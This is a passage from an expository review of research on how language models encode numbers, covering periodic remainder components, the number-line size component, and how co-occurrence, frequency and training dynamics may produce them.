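If the wrapping comes from how people write numbers, a different base should give different periods. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases. In base 10, probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. In base 15, the remainders they could read were those modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spectrum had peaks at seemingly arbitrary frequencies, and the probes did no better than chance.

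The proposed explanation is the Chinese remainder theorem. A network can add decimal digits by adding their remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5 separately, and it can add base-15 digits using remainders modulo 3 and 5. Base-16 digits can't be split this way because 16 is a power of 2 and has no two coprime factors greater than 1.

This account fits the three results, but it doesn't explain why the base-16 model failed to learn parity, which also wraps correctly in base 16. The model may have learned clock hands that the probes can't detect. For example, a hand that makes 3/16 of a turn with each step also wraps correctly after 16 steps, but odd and even numbers alternate around its circle, so a linear classifier can't separate them. Earlier research found that small transformers learn waves for addition modulo 113, which is prime, so a network doesn't need independent factors to use circles.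 Testing other powers of a prime, such as base 8 or 9, would show whether 16 is a special case.

### Why nearby numbers get similar vectors

Researchers have done much less work on the origin of the size component. The best explanation so far is that nearby numbers occur in similar places. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, if the association between two words fades exponentially with the distance between them, the strength of each wave in the embeddings is

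$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how slowly the association fades and $k$ is proportional to the wave's frequency. The slowest waves are therefore the strongest, and together they look much like a number line.

This formula can't also explain the spikes. If it applied to the numbers from 0 to 999, with an association that falls by about 63% over a distance of 500, the wave of period 10 would have about 1/19,000 of the power of the slowest wave. But the general theory doesn't require the association to fade smoothly with distance. If numbers that are a multiple of 10 apart also occurred together a little more often than other pairs, the same mathematics would add waves of period 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. A single table of co-occurrences could therefore, in principle, produce both components.

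Karkada and colleagues measured how the association fades for months and years, but nobody has shown the same pattern for ordinary numbers. Years are probably the closest case, and even they depart from the pattern in places. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss. In Gemma 2 2B, years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 also have unusually similar vectors. The researchers attribute this to the tokenizer, which splits years into digits, so this periodic pattern may have a different origin from the smooth curve.

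The words don't have to occur together. When the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The missing information came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs with December more often than with August. Numbers could get their order in the same way, from words that occur with small or large quantities. The models that Fu and colleagues trained with one number per segment would be ideal for testing this, but they reported results only for remainders.

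### What the frequency of numbers can explain

Co-occurrence can explain why numbers lie in order along a line, but not necessarily why the line is compressed for large numbers. Several researchers try to explain the compression by how often each number occurs. Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of the numbers 1 to 1,000 in web text and found that the frequency of a number $n$ falls roughly as $n^{-0.77}$, so a number ten times larger is about six times rarer.

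The idea, known as efficient coding, comes from neuroscience. A system with limited precision should spend most of it on the values it meets most often. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, derive what this means for a number line. The best position for a number is proportional to the share of all mentions that are no larger than it:

$$s(n) \propto \int_1^n p(m)\,dm$$

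Here $p(m)$ is the frequency of the number $m$. If $p(m)$ were proportional to $1/m$, the integral would be $\ln n$ and the line would be logarithmic. With the exponent Cacioli measured, the integral grows as $n^{0.23}$ instead, so the gap from 100 to 1,000 should be about 1.7 times as long as the gap from 10 to 100.

AlQuabeh and colleagues used PCA to measure ratios between 0.54 and 1.33 in the models that kept the numbers in order. These models compress large numbers even more than the formula predicts, so word frequency can't fully explain the compression. Wu and colleagues also found that models follow the prediction only in part. All 17 models they examined, with up to 72 billion parameters, had some neurons that respond most strongly to a particular mid-range number and others whose response rises or falls steadily with size.

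Frequency alone doesn't seem to put words in order either. When Cacioli tested 26 nouns about as common as his 26 numbers, the distances between the nouns' vectors reflected their meanings and were almost unrelated to their frequencies. Frequency might still affect the spacing of numbers that other statistics have put in order. The base version of Llama 3 8B has the same compressed line as the version trained to follow instructions, so the cause, whatever it is, acts during pretraining.

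*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) reports that the vectors of common numbers vary more between contexts, with a rank correlation of at least 0.83 in three models. People use a number like 2 in many more ways than 700, so the extra variation doesn't necessarily mean that models represent common numbers less precisely. Small numbers are also more common, so we can't use this result to separate the effect of frequency from that of size.

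All of this evidence is correlational. Cacioli observed a skewed distribution and a compressed line, but acknowledges that he did not change the distribution to see whether the line would change too.

### Which component comes first

Fu and colleagues tracked the periodic components throughout their transformer's pretraining but did not measure size. As the spikes grew, remainders became easier to read. Both changes were smooth from the start, without the sudden jumps that researchers have seen in networks trained on modular arithmetic.

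In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) come closest to recording how both components form, though only in a toy model. They trained a small network without attention to add two numbers from 1 to $N$, starting from very small random weights. The embeddings first formed an ordered line, and later the odd and even numbers moved apart.

The line comes from the answers that go with each number. A number $a$ can lead to any sum from $a + 1$ to $a + N$, all equally often. Two numbers $a$ and $b$ share $N - |a - b|$ of these possible sums, so the cosine similarity between their distributions of answers is

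$$1 - \frac{|a - b|}{N}$$

The similarity falls steadily as the numbers get further apart, and early in training the similarities between the embeddings closely matched this pattern. To learn anything more exact, the network has to use the second number. The part of the update that does this is multiplied by the second number's embedding, which is tiny at first, so the network starts learning approximate size earlier.

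Size has no such advantage in modular addition, because every number leads to every answer equally often. At first, the embeddings all pointed in nearly the same direction, and the network could not do the task. Later, they formed a ring on which adjacent numbers differed by 19, such as 1, 20 and 39.

It is less clear why the network that learned ordinary addition separated odd from even numbers. Yao and colleagues attribute the split to statistics that include the second number. These match the later embeddings well, but the comparison used a list of weights adjusted to give the best match. For addition, the resulting similarity is the overlap between that list and a shifted copy of itself, which can imitate many patterns that depend only on $a - b$, so a good match doesn't explain why the period is 2. The period can't come from decimal digits, because this network is never given any.

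The GPT-2-XL that Zhou trained from scratch resembles the early stage of this toy model, in that it represents approximate size but not remainders. No experiment has tracked both components during pretraining, so it is unknown whether language models go through such a stage. A size probe on the checkpoints that Fu and colleagues used to study remainders would show which component comes first. Their model trained on randomly drawn numbers could also help separate the two explanations of size. In its training text, large numbers differ from small ones only in being rarer, so any number line in the embeddings would have to come from frequency.
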